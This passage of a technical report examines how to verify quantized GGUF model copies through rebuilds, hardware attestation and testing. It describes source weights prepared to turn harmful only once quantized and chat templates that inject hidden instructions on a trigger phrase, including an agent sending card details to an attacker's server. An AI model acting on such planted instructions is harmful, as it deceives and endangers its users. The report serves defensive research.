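The user's software still needs a rule for copies that nobody has checked yet. A popular copy can have millions of downloads within days, as Unsloth's Qwen3.8 files did, so a result that is a week late would come too late for many users. An app could wait for one rebuild to match before recommending a new copy, and show a warning if someone downloads it sooner.

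Rebuilds still can't catch malicious source weights or honest mistakes, such as the missing chat templates that Patodiya found. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that malicious source weights are a practical attack on GGUF copies.

### Who would pay for the rebuilds

Quantizing needs no special hardware. Liu and Tsai ran their experiments on one Apple M4 machine and one x86 workstation, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. They don't give a cost per model, but a rough estimate is possible.

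If a rented 16-core server costs $0.80 an hour and takes five minutes to quantize a 7B model once, rebuilding all 26 sizes that a converter like bartowski might offer would take a little over two hours and cost about $1.70. The 405-billion-parameter Llama model is about 58 times as large, so at the same rate its 26 sizes would take 125 hours and cost about $100, plus storage for 810 gigabytes of source weights. If the thousand most popular repositories were on average four times the size of a 7B model, rebuilding all of them once would cost about $7,000. Some formats take much longer than five minutes, and checking on two types of processor would double the cost, but a foundation or a medium-sized company could afford even ten times this amount.

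People's time would probably cost more than the servers. An engineer who earns $100 an hour and spends an afternoon on one unexplained mismatch costs as much as rebuilding more than 200 small models. This is the best argument for the compiler flag and an automatic manifest, which make mismatches rare enough that the remaining ones are worth investigating.

Several organizations have a reason to do the work:

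- **Hugging Face** already stores the source weights and the copies, so it wouldn't have to transfer anything. But it would be checking some of its own conversions, so it should be only one of several rebuilders.
- **Other converters** already download the source weights of every popular model and know the software well. They compete for downloads, which gives them a motive to report a rival's mismatch.
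- **Companies that deploy these models** could rebuild the few files they use for their own protection. Publishing the results would cost them almost nothing extra.
- **App makers** could fund rebuilders to protect their users, although LM Studio's makers would then need someone else to check the copies they publish themselves.

Rival converters and companies that use the models seem the most practical groups to start with, because they would be doing most of the work anyway. They would need somewhere to publish their results, and a neutral body such as the Open Source Security Foundation could run a log for them. Independent rebuilders already do similar work for Debian's software packages.

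None of this would help with copies like the older 7B file, whose build environment may be lost. If an old copy is still popular, the converter could quantize the model again with a recent release and publish the new file with a manifest. For a 7B model, that would take a few minutes of computing, far less time than searching for the original compiler settings.

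## Attested conversion on hosted or protected machines

Rebuilding a copy to check it takes time, so the result may not be ready for people who download the copy on the first day. The machine that runs the conversion can instead sign a statement of what it did, which is ready as soon as the file is. The signer can be a hosted build service, which records the commands it ran, or a processor, which identifies the program it ran.

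### A build service signs for its own work

GitHub, the main site for sharing source code, also runs jobs for its users on its own machines. A job follows a workflow, which is a file of commands in the user's repository. GitHub's *Introducing Artifact Attestations* (2024) describes signed statements that link a finished file to the workflow behind it. A volunteer who quantizes a Qwen model with 7 billion weights could use them like this:

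1. The volunteer writes a workflow that downloads Qwen's source weights, checks their hashes, fetches a llama.cpp release and runs the two conversion commands.
2. GitHub starts a fresh virtual machine and runs the workflow.
3. The last step hashes the finished GGUF file and asks for an attestation. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that names the workflow, not a person.
4. The signed statement ties the file's hash to the repository and the workflow.
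5. The user runs GitHub's checking command, `gh attestation verify`, on the downloaded file and gives the repository they expect.

The statement doesn't automatically list the files the workflow downloaded. A dishonest volunteer could write a workflow that fetches a ready-made GGUF file with a backdoor and presents it as the output, and the attestation would still be valid. Anyone who read the workflow could notice this, but few users will read it.

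A shared workflow would solve most of this problem. llama.cpp's developers, for example, could publish one that accepts only a model's name, its revision and the quantization settings, and does everything else. Volunteers would call it from their own repositories, and users would check that a copy came from that workflow.

GitHub rates its attestations using SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry standard for evidence about builds. According to GitHub, an ordinary attestation reaches Level 2, which is meant to protect against tampering after the build. A shared workflow can reach Level 3, which also covers tampering during the build. At both levels, users have to trust GitHub.

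### A processor signs for the program it ran

Some server processors can run a virtual machine in a trusted execution environment, where the memory is encrypted and the host's operating system and administrators can't read or change it. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that the chipmaker burns secret numbers into each processor, which derives a signing key from them. The chipmaker publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

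As the protected machine starts, the processor computes a measurement, which is a single hash that depends on everything it loads. Arko and Asad (2026), in *Kettle*, a paper on their company's build system, give the rule:

new measurement = hash(old measurement, hash of the next component)

The components include the firmware, the operating system and the build program. If the host alters one of them or loads them in a different order, the final measurement changes.

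On a protected machine, the Qwen job would go like this:

1. A cloud provider starts the machine from a public image that contains llama.cpp and a small recording program.
2. The recorder hashes the source weights, the importance matrix, the chat template and the settings.
3. llama.cpp converts and quantizes the model.
4. The recorder hashes the finished file and writes a document that lists all the inputs and the output.
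5. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and the document's hash.

The user's software then makes three checks, which Arko and Asad describe for ordinary software. The report must be signed by a genuine chip and contain an approved measurement. The document's hash must match the one in the report. The downloaded file's hash must match the one in the document. For a converted model, the software should also compare the source weights' hash with the publisher's signed list.

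A measurement is only a number, so somebody has to connect it to readable source code. *They don't care about this* (2026) explains that this usually means recompiling the source and getting an identical program. Rebuilding is therefore still necessary with attestation, but much less often, because outsiders rebuild the conversion program once per release and the result applies to every model converted with it.

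### What the prototypes did and cost

*Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on ordinary software. Its prototype runs GitHub jobs inside Amazon's protected machines. Because a build can execute any code in the project, the prototype runs the build in a sandbox and keeps the recorder outside. The recorder accepts the hash of the source code only once, before the build starts, so malicious code can't change it later.

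They built eleven projects, including five Debian packages that nobody had managed to make reproducible. The table compares build times on an ordinary machine and on a protected one with two kinds of sandbox. It leaves out the 42 seconds the protected machine takes to start.

| Project | Ordinary machine | Protected, standard sandbox | Protected, hardened sandbox |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All eleven | 1 h 22 min | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 14 min |
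| Clang compiler | 54 min | 63 min | 79 min |
| NeoVim editor | 185 s | 167 s | 312 s |

The total rose by 14 percent with the standard sandbox and by 62 percent with the hardened one. With the standard sandbox, NeoVim built faster on the protected machine, probably because that machine keeps all its files in memory.

None of these builds was a quantization. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, with a protocol for quantizing a model inside a protected machine. The machine hashes the model before and after quantization, signs the pair of hashes and publishes them in a transparency log. Other people can then accept the small model as a quantized version of the large one, even if the large one is secret. The signed pair has no separate entry for an importance matrix or a recipe, so either the measured image would have to include them or the protocol would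 need extra fields.

Schnabl and colleagues give costs for running a model in a protected machine but not for quantizing one. As a rough estimate, quantizing the 7B model would take five minutes on 16 cores, as in the previous section, and Hugenroth and colleagues' standard overhead would add about a minute and a half. Schnabl and colleagues needed up to two minutes to copy a 4-bit 8B model into the protected machine, so copying 14 gigabytes of source weights might take six minutes. The whole job would take a little over 12 minutes and cost about 30 cents on a machine that rents for $1.36 an hour.

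Memory is a bigger constraint for large models. The source weights, full-precision GGUF file and finished copy of a 7B model together take up about 32 gigabytes, which fits in the 64 gigabytes that Hugenroth and colleagues gave their largest builds. For the 405-billion-weight Llama model, the same files take up almost 1.9 terabytes, so the machine would have to keep them in outside storage and check their hashes whenever it read them back.

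A conversion with several steps needs several attestations. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) links them by including the hash of each step's attestation in the next one. For a GGUF copy, the chain could run from the publisher's files through the full-precision GGUF file to the quantized copy. The *Atlas* prototype used Intel's protected machines and added less than 8 percent to training time in preliminary tests.

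Companies could use these statements to decide which models to admit to their systems. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that checks a model's signed claims and then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. The four-page paper describes how to test the gate, but Tan and colleagues didn't build it or measure anything. The claims they list cover training and release but not quantization. Since the gate quarantines models with too little evidence, a strict version would probably hold back almost every converted copy available today.

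### Proving the arithmetic instead

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust a chipmaker or a build service. It lets someone prove that they did a calculation correctly without revealing private inputs, and others can check the proof without repeating the calculation. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) applies the idea to compilers, to prove that a particular compiler turned a given source program into a given binary.

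Nobody seems to have published a proof for a whole GGUF conversion. Most related work on language models proves something else. For instance, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers training. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) quantizes models so that proving their answers takes less computation, but it doesn't prove that the quantization was faithful.

*VeriLoRA* (2025) contains a useful building block. As part of a proof about fine-tuning, it shows that individual numbers were rounded correctly. Applied to a weight w with scale s and code q, the proof would show that

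w = s × q + r, where r is between −s/2 and s/2

This rule would block some tampering. At a scale of 0.060, the weight of 0.149 from the earlier rounding example would have to get code 2, because code 3 leaves an error of −0.031, outside the limit of 0.030. But if the converter lowers the scale to 0.059, code 3 leaves an error of −0.028 and passes. The proof would therefore also have to show that the converter chose the scale honestly. For llama.cpp, that means proving the scale search for each of the model's millions of blocks.

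Even proofs about a model's answers take a lot of computation. Schnabl and colleagues describe one such system as orders of magnitude slower than their own approach. For example, the method in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) cuts each matrix multiplication into small segments, proves every segment and merges the proofs in pairs until one is left. A proof of quantization might take less computation overall, since the converter needs it only once per file. But when the inputs are public, the alternative is a rebuild that costs a few cents.

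### Conversions that nobody can repeat

Attestation is most valuable where a rebuild isn't possible. GPTQ and AWQ, two popular non-GGUF quantization methods, run on graphics processors (GPUs). GPTQ rounds a layer's weights a few at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for the error, so a tiny early difference can affect many later weights. Liu and Tsai didn't test these methods, but they expect some GPU conversions may not give the same bytes on every machine and would then need attestation.

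Protected hardware is less developed for GPUs, though. Spoczynski and colleagues describe GPU attestation as a gap, and Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the protected mode on Nvidia's H100 didn't extend across several GPUs. GPTQ quantizes a model layer by layer, so one GPU may be enough. A build service could also do the conversion on ordinary GPUs and sign for it, if users are willing to trust the service.

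A company might calibrate a model on customer conversations that it can't publish. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a certificate for software builds that reveals only the hashes of the private source code and settings. A similar certificate for a quantized model would show that the company used one particular text, so it couldn't later claim to have used another, but users still couldn't tell whether the text was suitable.

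Attestation would help with importance matrices even when the text is public, because Liu and Tsai couldn't recompute bartowski's matrix exactly. A protected machine that computed the matrix could sign the hashes of the text and the matrix together.

Attestation can't verify old files that rebuilding fails to reproduce, such as bartowski's Q4_K_M copy of the 7B Qwen model, because the machine has to record the conversion while it happens. A converter who still needs an old llama.cpp release could run it again on an attested machine, but this would produce a new file and provide no evidence about the one people already have.

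### What users still have to trust

An attestation shows that an approved program ran, but the program may have bugs or accept harmful settings. llama.cpp's quantizer can overwrite metadata and remove whole layers, and a processor would sign attestations for those runs too. The signed document must therefore list every option, and the user's software needs a rule for which options are acceptable. An attested conversion also carries over any backdoor in the source weights. Arko and Asad make the same point about ordinary source code.

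A malicious file can also compromise the conversion program that opens it. If the Safetensors bot that HiddenLayer took over had been on a protected machine, code hidden in a PyTorch file would still have run there. Using a fresh machine for each job would have limited the damage to the attacker's own model, and a sandbox would have kept the code away from the recorder.

Someone with physical access to the machine is harder to guard against. Arko and Asad exclude attacks that involve attaching devices to the memory connections or opening the chip. A volunteer who runs a protected machine at home could attempt such an attack, so an attestation from a large cloud provider's data centre is more convincing.

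Researchers have broken these protections several times. The BadRAM attack got around AMD's safeguards by making two memory addresses lead to the same physical location. Hugenroth and colleagues point out that chipmakers usually fix such flaws with new firmware. The signed report includes the firmware version, so users can reject files from vulnerable machines. Hugenroth and colleagues also argue that tampering is harder than spying because the attacker has to act while the job is running.

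That argument doesn't help if an attacker extracts the signing key. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to recover attestation keys from up-to-date Intel servers. With such a key, an attacker can sign a report for a conversion that never happened. Users would have to reject reports from the affected processors, and converters would have to redo the conversions elsewhere.

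Hugenroth and colleagues suggest running the same build on processors from several chipmakers. If the outputs match, users are safe as long as at least one chipmaker's protection holds. This could work for GGUF files, since the right compiler setting lets llama.cpp produce identical results on different machines. It won't work for conversions that produce different bytes each time, which are the ones that most need attestation.

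### Whether Hugging Face could do this

Hugging Face doesn't appear to attest the copies that its GGUF My Repo service makes, but it could start without special hardware. It already stores the source weights and their hashes. For each job, it could sign a statement listing the source revision, the llama.cpp version, the settings and the hash of the finished file. The service puts its output in the user's own repository, where the user can later replace it. The signed statement would let people check whether a file is the original output.

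Users would still depend on Hugging Face's systems, which an intruder entered in July 2026. Protected machines would reduce that dependence if users got the list of approved measurements from someone other than Hugging Face. The service would also have to update less often. It now fetches the latest llama.cpp code every six hours, so outsiders could have to rebuild and approve up to 1,460 different programs a year. Weekly updates would reduce that to 52.

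Liu and Tsai would use attestation only where a rebuild isn't available. It makes sense for a service like this one to use both. An attestation would protect people who download a popular model in its first hours, and the signed list of inputs would give rebuilders most of what they need to check the copy afterwards.

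## Faithful copies that fail or do harm

A matching rebuild or a valid attestation shows that a converted copy is exactly what its inputs and settings produce. But researchers have found or made copies that could pass both checks but shouldn't be used. Some barely work because the quantization settings don't suit the model. Others are harmful because an attacker prepared the source weights to misbehave once quantized, or hid instructions in the chat template.

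### Seven Ollama copies that can't write code

In August 2026, Patodiya tested 305 copies of 35 models from Ollama's official library, including 291 quantized copies. These were all the eligible copies of up to 8 gigabytes from 15 lines of models that can follow instructions and write code. Patodiya also tested 22 popular community files from Hugging Face.

Patodiya first tested each copy on 15 short Python tasks from HumanEval+, a standard set of 164 programming tasks with automatic tests. Patodiya chose easy tasks that 23 working versions of Qwen's coding models had all solved, so a copy that failed most of them probably had something wrong with it. A copy was suspect if it solved at most 2 of the 15 while high-precision copies of the same model typically solved at least 8. Patodiya then tested the suspect copies on all 164 tasks and classed those that solved under 10 percent as non-functional.

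All seven suspects failed the longer test. Patodiya rebuilt five of them, and also made new versions of those five with an importance matrix, which Ollama's files lack:

| Ollama copy | Tasks solved (of 164) | Tasks solved with an importance matrix |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B q2_K | 0 | 106–113 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B q3_K_S | 0 | 13–30 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B q3_K_M | 0 | 76–89 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B q3_K_L | 0 | 80–86 |
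| Phi-3.5-mini q2_K | 0 | 37 |
| Llama 3.2 1B q2_K | 0 | not rebuilt |
| Llama 3.2 1B q3_K_S | 6 | not rebuilt |

The seven copies make up 2.3 percent of the total and come from only three of the 35 models. All seven are among the 48 copies that use a 2-bit or 3-bit format and have at most four billion weights. About 15 percent of those 48 failed, and none of the other 257 copies was suspect. The danger is therefore greatest for people whose computers have little memory, because they have the most reason to choose such small files.

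The broken copies run at normal speed and show no error message. When Patodiya asked for a one-line function that returns the length of a string, the q2_K copy of the Qwen model produced unrelated words, beginning "program9 demon1 bil mess". The q3_K_M copy wrote a fluent introduction, the first line of the function and a description of what it does, but no working code. A user could easily conclude that Qwen had released a bad model.

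Patodiya reported the Qwen failures on Ollama's GitHub page. Another user reproduced one of them on a different machine and suggested the lack of an importance matrix might be the cause. Patodiya doesn't mention any reply from Ollama. In October the library was still serving the original versions of the five files Patodiya had rebuilt, with no warning on their pages.

### The broken files were faithful copies

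An early version of Patodiya's study wrongly blamed conversion errors for the failure of the Qwen and Phi copies. It compared them with working files by bartowski, who had used an importance matrix, so the comparison couldn't distinguish a damaged file from one made with different settings.

For the new version, Patodiya downloaded the source weights, converted them and quantized them without an importance matrix. All 434 tensors matched in each of the four Qwen copies. All 197 matched in the Phi copy after Patodiya stored 32 of them in 2 bits, as Ollama's file does, instead of the 3 bits llama.cpp now uses. The rebuilt files also failed the tests. A rebuilder following Liu and Tsai's proposed scheme would have correctly reported these weights as a match.

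An importance matrix repaired most of the damage without any change to the source weights, software or recipe. Each Qwen file solved 6 to 13 more tasks with a matrix made from Python code than with one made from Wikipedia articles. The repaired files still solved fewer tasks than Ollama's 4-bit copy, which solved 132. The 2-bit version did better than the larger 3-bit ones, and Patodiya couldn't explain why.

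The Phi result has two causes. Storing those 32 tensors in 3 bits raised the score from 0 to 21, and adding an importance matrix raised it to 37. A file by bartowski with the older recipe and a matrix solved 34, so the matrix seems to help with either recipe. Ollama's 4-bit copy solved 74.

Quantizing to 2 or 3 bits without a matrix failed for the 3B model but worked for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a smaller model from the same family. The smaller model's four low-bit copies solved 13 to 15 of the 15 screening tasks, and their weights also matched a rebuild without a matrix. llama.cpp already blocks quantizing without a matrix for its very smallest formats, but extending the block to all 2-bit and 3-bit formats would rule out working copies like these. Nobody could have predicted the 3B model's failure from the settings alone, so someone has to run each file.

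Comparing two uploaders' files may not help either. The broken Phi weights circulate under four names, so a user who suspected a bad copy and tried another uploader's could have got the same weights again and blamed the model.

A missing chat template causes a different kind of failure. Two deepseek-coder-6.7B files from TheBloke recovered once Patodiya supplied the right template. Without it, 28 of their 30 answers in the screening test continued into invented turns of conversation, and most answers on the full set ran to the length limit.

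### A test before publication

Patodiya proposes that registries test each file before they list it:

1. Measure the copy's perplexity (how badly it predicts text), if a 16-bit version is available for comparison, and flag the copy if its score is many times worse.
2. Run the 15 tasks. Publish the copy if it solves at least 9 and has no perplexity flag.
3. Run all 164 tasks on any flagged copy that isn't a suspect, and publish it if it solves at least 17.
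4. Rebuild a suspect to find out whether the file is damaged. Then make a version with an importance matrix, test that version, and withhold it if it fails as well.

The 15 tasks took a median of 30 seconds and at most 105 seconds on one consumer graphics card, not counting the download. Even at 105 seconds per file, a registry could screen all 305 files in about nine hours. Perplexity would also have caught the five broken files that Patodiya measured. The q2_K copy of the Qwen model had a perplexity of 66,391, compared with 11.5 for the 16-bit version, while the working 4-bit copies of the Qwen and Phi models were within about 5 percent of their 16-bit versions. But Patodiya chose the threshold after seeing the results and doesn't know how many good files it would flag.

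To look for failures that the screen had missed, Patodiya ran another 49 tasks on 66 copies that had passed it. None of them was non-functional, but the sample is small. From the 56 copies drawn at random, Patodiya calculates with 95 percent confidence only that at most 22 of the 223 untested or randomly tested copies are non-functional.

Comparing a copy only with others in the same library can miss a failure when all of them do badly, as the copies of deepseek-coder-1.3B did. All twelve, including the 16-bit one, solved between 1 and 6 of the 15 tasks, so none stood out. The 16-bit copy solved 16 of the 164 tasks, about 10 percent, while the model's developers report 65 percent on an easier version of the same set. The missing field for the tokenizer's splitting rule may be the cause, but Patodiya couldn't confirm it. A registry should therefore also compare its best copy with the publisher's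 reported score. The proposed gate's fixed minimum of 17 tasks would also catch most of these copies.

The screen covers only Python, so a copy could pass and still be bad at translation or answering questions. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) examines another kind of damage, in which small, heavily quantized GGUF models still use rare words correctly but can no longer define them. Neither a coding test nor a quick look at the model's writing would show this.

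### What a short test can't certify

A copy that passes an easy test can still be much worse than the original. Ollama's 2-bit copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B solved 13 of the 15 screening tasks but only 10 of the 49 additional ones, while the 4-bit copy solved 28 of the additional tasks.

Converters and publishers often claim that a quantized model is practically as good as the original. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 such claims from research papers, official model cards and software vendors. None of the claimants stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent, or released the question-by-question answers that outsiders would need to check the claim. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false, and thinks several are very probably correct.

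A small difference in overall score can hide many changed answers. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The median difference in score was 2.2 percentage points, but the median share of questions where one model was right and the other wrong was 12 percent. In 145 comparisons the scores were identical, and in 128 of those the models still got different questions right. In the most extreme case, on a set of 198 questions, each model got 34 right that the other got wrong.

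The number of questions needed to certify a copy depends on how often the two models disagree. Singh uses this formula:

n = p × ((1.645 + 0.842) / m)²

Here p is the share of questions that only one of the models answers correctly, and m is the largest difference in score that the tester would accept. The two constants correspond to a risk of at most 5 percent of certifying a copy outside that margin and an 80 percent chance of passing a copy that truly matches the original. With p at 0.12 and m at 0.02, the tester needs 1,855 questions. Halving m to 0.01 requires four times as many.

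By the same formula, a short test can certify a copy only loosely. Singh gives no figure for disagreement on HumanEval, but if it were also 12 percent, running all 164 tasks could certify a copy only to within about 7 points, and running 15 tasks only to within about 22. Patodiya's screen is good at its purpose, finding copies that have collapsed, but a registry that publishes a copy after that screen shouldn't describe the copy as equivalent to the original.

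A longer test is still practical for popular files. At Patodiya's speed of about two seconds per task, 1,855 tasks of similar length would take about an hour per copy, plus an hour for the source weights. The publisher is well placed to run it because it already tests the original and can keep the answers to each question. A converter also has the source weights and could do the same for its most popular sizes.

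Whoever runs the test should also publish the scoring method. When Singh rescored the same model output with a different rule for finding the final answer, the score on a set of maths problems rose from 23 to 57 percent. In Patodiya's tests, a time limit made every copy fail one of the 15 tasks. When Patodiya ran the tests one at a time, 275 of the 305 copies passed that task. If testers release the individual answers, other people can find mistakes like these.

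### Source weights that turn harmful when quantized

The broken Ollama copies were accidents. An attacker can also arrange for an honest converter to produce a harmful copy.

The attack is possible because quantization turns many different models into the same small file. In the toy block from the first section, at a scale of 0.060, every weight between 0.27 and 0.33 gets the code 5. An attacker who has a harmful quantized model can look for full-precision weights that behave well but round to it, or nearly to it, and then release those weights. People who test them find nothing wrong, and the harmful behaviour appears only after somebody quantizes them.

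*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) first demonstrated this attack on language models, for simple formats where the attacker can calculate exactly which weights round to which code. Egashira and colleagues showed a year later that it also works on GGUF. GGUF's search for the best scale makes the exact calculation impractical, but the attack can succeed even if some of the codes change.

They prepared separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B for three kinds of harm. With the popular Q4_K_M format, the results were:

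| Share of the model's answers | Original, full precision | Prepared model, full precision | Prepared model, quantized |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Code with no detected security flaw | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Mentions a brand the attacker chose | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Refuses a harmless request | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |

At full precision, the model that had been prepared to write insecure code looked safer than the original, which could attract careful users. Its quantized copy also did well on ordinary tests, solving 36.5 percent of the tasks in HumanEval, against 37.9 percent for the original model at full precision. A registry that checked only whether the code worked would probably have published the copy.

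The attacker doesn't have to guess which size people will download. Egashira and colleagues also prepared one model to misbehave in nine GGUF formats at once. Depending on the format, 11 to 44 percent of the code it wrote had no detected flaw, compared with 100 percent at full precision. In another experiment, they prepared four smaller models to answer dangerous requests. The Q4_K_M copies complied 75 to 94 percent of the time, compared with at most 15 percent for the same models at full precision.

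Liu and Tsai ran Egashira and colleagues' public code on a model with half a billion weights and didn't get a working attack. This is weak evidence that the attack is difficult, because they describe the run as preliminary, trained for only a few hundred steps, and used a smaller model than any in Egashira and colleagues' main experiments.

A better reason for doubt is that the attack depends on how the converter quantizes the model. Chen and colleagues point out that small changes, such as rounding some weights the other way, can make such backdoors much less effective. When Egashira and colleagues tried GPTQ, a different quantization method, the share of code without a detected flaw still fell from 96 to 43 percent, but the brand appeared in only about 1 percent of answers. Using an importance matrix changes the scales, and their main GGUF experiments didn't use one. A converter who does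 may weaken the attack without knowing it, though an attacker who can guess the matrix might be able to compensate.

Signatures, rebuilds and attestations can't reveal this attack, because the conversion is faithful. An official quantization doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker. But the attacker is more likely to be a stranger who releases a modified version of a well-known model, so an official quantization from Qwen does help people who trust Qwen and want one of its models.

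Someone who runs the source weights and the copy side by side could notice the difference. If a copy refuses 24 percent of harmless requests, eleven such requests give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one refusal. But the tester has to include the right kind of prompt. A test of refusals won't reveal that a copy writes insecure code, and presumably an attacker could also limit the harm to one unusual topic.

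### Defences that change the file

Converters can also try to disrupt the attack without knowing whether there is one. The simplest way is to add a little random noise to the source weights before quantizing them. Egashira and colleagues found that this worked for GGUF, but the right amount depended on the model. The amount needed to protect Qwen2.5-3B made Llama 3.1 8B noticeably worse, while a tenth of that amount was enough to protect Llama.

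*Breaking the Rounding Trap* introduces QuantGuard, a defence that adjusts how the quantizer rounds the weights. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) compares QuantGuard with several other defences and with the paper's own new method. The table shows how often three models answered harmful requests after one of the attacks. The last column shows how much the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, changed from that of the undefended copy.

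| Defence | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 88.2% | 91.7% | 91.1% | – |
| Less noise | 33.1% | 43.3% | 6.7% | +1.1 to +2.7 |
| Ten times as much noise | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | −2.7 to +0.7 |
| QVec | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | −11.4 to −4.9 |
| FlipGuard | 22.7% | 0.0% | 10.9% | −2.9 to −0.4 |
| QuantGuard | 0.2% | 63.0% | 0.0% | −0.3 to +1.4 |
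| ReQOR | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% | +0.9 to +3.2 |

QuantGuard worked almost everywhere in these tests but failed badly on the Gemma model. According to Seo and colleagues, the older defences also largely fail against a newer attack that plants a few extreme weights, while ReQOR still helps. Three of the older methods, Noise, QVec and FlipGuard, also need tuning, and in these studies the researchers tuned them by measuring how often the attack succeeded. A converter who doesn't know what the attacker planned can't do that.

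These results may not apply to GGUF files. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026), which introduced the attack in the table, covers people who quantize models themselves to simpler formats such as INT8 and NF4.

Some defences also conflict with checking a copy by rebuilding it. Liu and Tsai note that a defence which rounds weights differently produces a file that no longer matches the standard conversion. A rebuilder who didn't know about the defence would report a mismatch, which would make a careful converter look dishonest.

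The manifest can resolve this for random noise by listing the amount of noise, the program that generated it and its starting number, so that a rebuilder can add exactly the same noise. QuantGuard is harder to repeat because it adjusts its rounding over many rounds of optimization, probably on a graphics card. A converter who uses it may need an attestation instead. ReQOR leaves the quantized weights unchanged and adds a separate correction, whose compact form uses about 3 percent more memory. The quantized file could still match a rebuild, but the user's software would have to support the correction, and somebody would have to vouch for it too.

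### Instructions hidden in the chat template

An attacker can change a model's behavior through its chat template without altering the weights. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) made templates that worked normally until a user's message contained a chosen everyday phrase. The template then added a hidden instruction, which the model treated as coming from the app's operator.

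In tests on 18 models from seven families, a trigger phrase in the conversation activated an instruction hidden in the chat template. When that instruction called for plausible but wrong answers, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90 to 15 percent. Without the phrase, accuracy hardly changed. The attack worked about equally well in llama.cpp, Ollama and two other engines, because they all run the template before passing the conversation to the model.

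Models that follow instructions well were generally more vulnerable, so a user can't rely on a better model for protection. The largest Llama model's accuracy fell from 97 percent to almost zero, while the smallest's fell from 72 to 19 percent. Some models were exceptions, such as Qwen3-4B, which still got 68 percent right.

The harm is greater when the model can act for the user. In one experiment, a shopping agent filled in an order form on a mock website. In all four trials with the phrase, it sent invented card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. Defences against malicious web pages and emails gave no usable protection, because the hidden instruction came from the template. One cut the attack's success rate for a Mistral model from 83 to 36 percent, but the agent then completed none of its normal tasks.

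Fogel and colleagues uploaded poisoned GGUF files to Hugging Face, where the security scan raised no warning, and then removed them. They had told the company about the problem in June 2025, and it replied that this wasn't a vulnerability in its system and planned no immediate changes. LM Studio replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download. Seventeen months later, criminals used malicious templates in the files that Malspark found.

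In its answer, LM Studio asks too much of its users. Most of them don't know that the file contains a program, and the researchers' change added fewer than ten lines to templates that can be hundreds of lines long. An app's makers can check templates much more easily, and they need to do it only once for all users.

The best check is to compare the template with the publisher's. Templates are plain text, so the comparison avoids the rounding differences that complicate rebuilds. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that makes this comparison, but they warn that it also flags harmless changes. It would flag all of Unsloth's repaired templates, for example, so somebody has to read the differences and decide whether they are harmful.

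Software can do some of that reading. A scanner could look for templates that search the user's message for a particular phrase and then add an instruction, but attackers can disguise such code. *BadTemplate* (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether templates contained malicious instructions, and found that the model could miss them. A current model may well do better, but a clean result still wouldn't prove that a template is safe.

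There are few enough templates that people could help review them. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted about 1.8 million GGUF files, but Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 different templates among them. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take about 520 hours, or 13 weeks of full-time work for one reviewer. The hub could start with templates that differ from the publisher's and then review new ones as they appear.

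An app could also avoid the problem by using the publisher's template unless the user chooses another. This would block a malicious template from a converter, and it would have fixed TheBloke's two files. The app would need to find the right source repository, check the publisher's signature on the template, and have a way to accept genuine repairs, perhaps with a short explanation of what changed.

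### Who can catch each fault

The converter, the registry, the publisher and the user see different parts of the process, so each can catch some faults more easily than others.

| Fault | Converter | Registry or hub | Publisher | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy barely works | Can test it and fix the settings | Can refuse to list it | Can recommend settings that work | Will notice, but may blame the model |
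| Copy is somewhat worse | Can compare it with the source weights | Can ask for test results | Has the original's results to compare with | Unlikely to notice |
| Source weights misbehave once quantized | Can compare both versions or add a defence | Can do the same for popular models | May be the attacker | Could notice obvious harm |
| Template contains hidden instructions | May be the attacker | Can compare every template with the original | Can sign the correct template | Can replace the template, with the right tools |

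Converters should run the short test because they can repair a broken copy within minutes by adding an importance matrix or the right template. Registries should repeat it, since converters will sometimes forget and some will be dishonest. Ollama has the clearest duty to repeat the test because it offers the files under its own name.

Large converters are the most practical defence against source weights that misbehave only when quantized, because they handle both versions of the model before most users download either. They should pay most attention to modified models from little-known accounts, where the publisher's reputation offers the least protection. No test covers every possible harm, so a good result should reduce a user's suspicion but not remove it.

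Any of these parties could sign a test statement. It should include the file's hash, the individual answers, the scoring method, the engine's version and the template. Without the template, even an honest tester's score could mislead people, as could have happened with TheBloke's two files.

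## Quantized copies issued by the publishers themselves

A publisher already has the original model's test results and a name that users trust. If it also vouched for the quantized copies, most users wouldn't have to judge converters. Some publishers make their own quantized copies, some sign what they release, and some test or endorse copies made by others, but few do all three. IBM makes quantized copies but doesn't appear to sign them, NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue, and Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that trains the Kimi models, tests how other companies run them.

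### IBM's Granite pipeline

IBM quantizes its Granite models with GitHub workflows that anyone can read. According to IBM's *gguf* guide, a release goes like this:

1. A maintainer lists the source repositories and number formats in a workflow file, then publishes a tagged release on GitHub, which starts the workflow.
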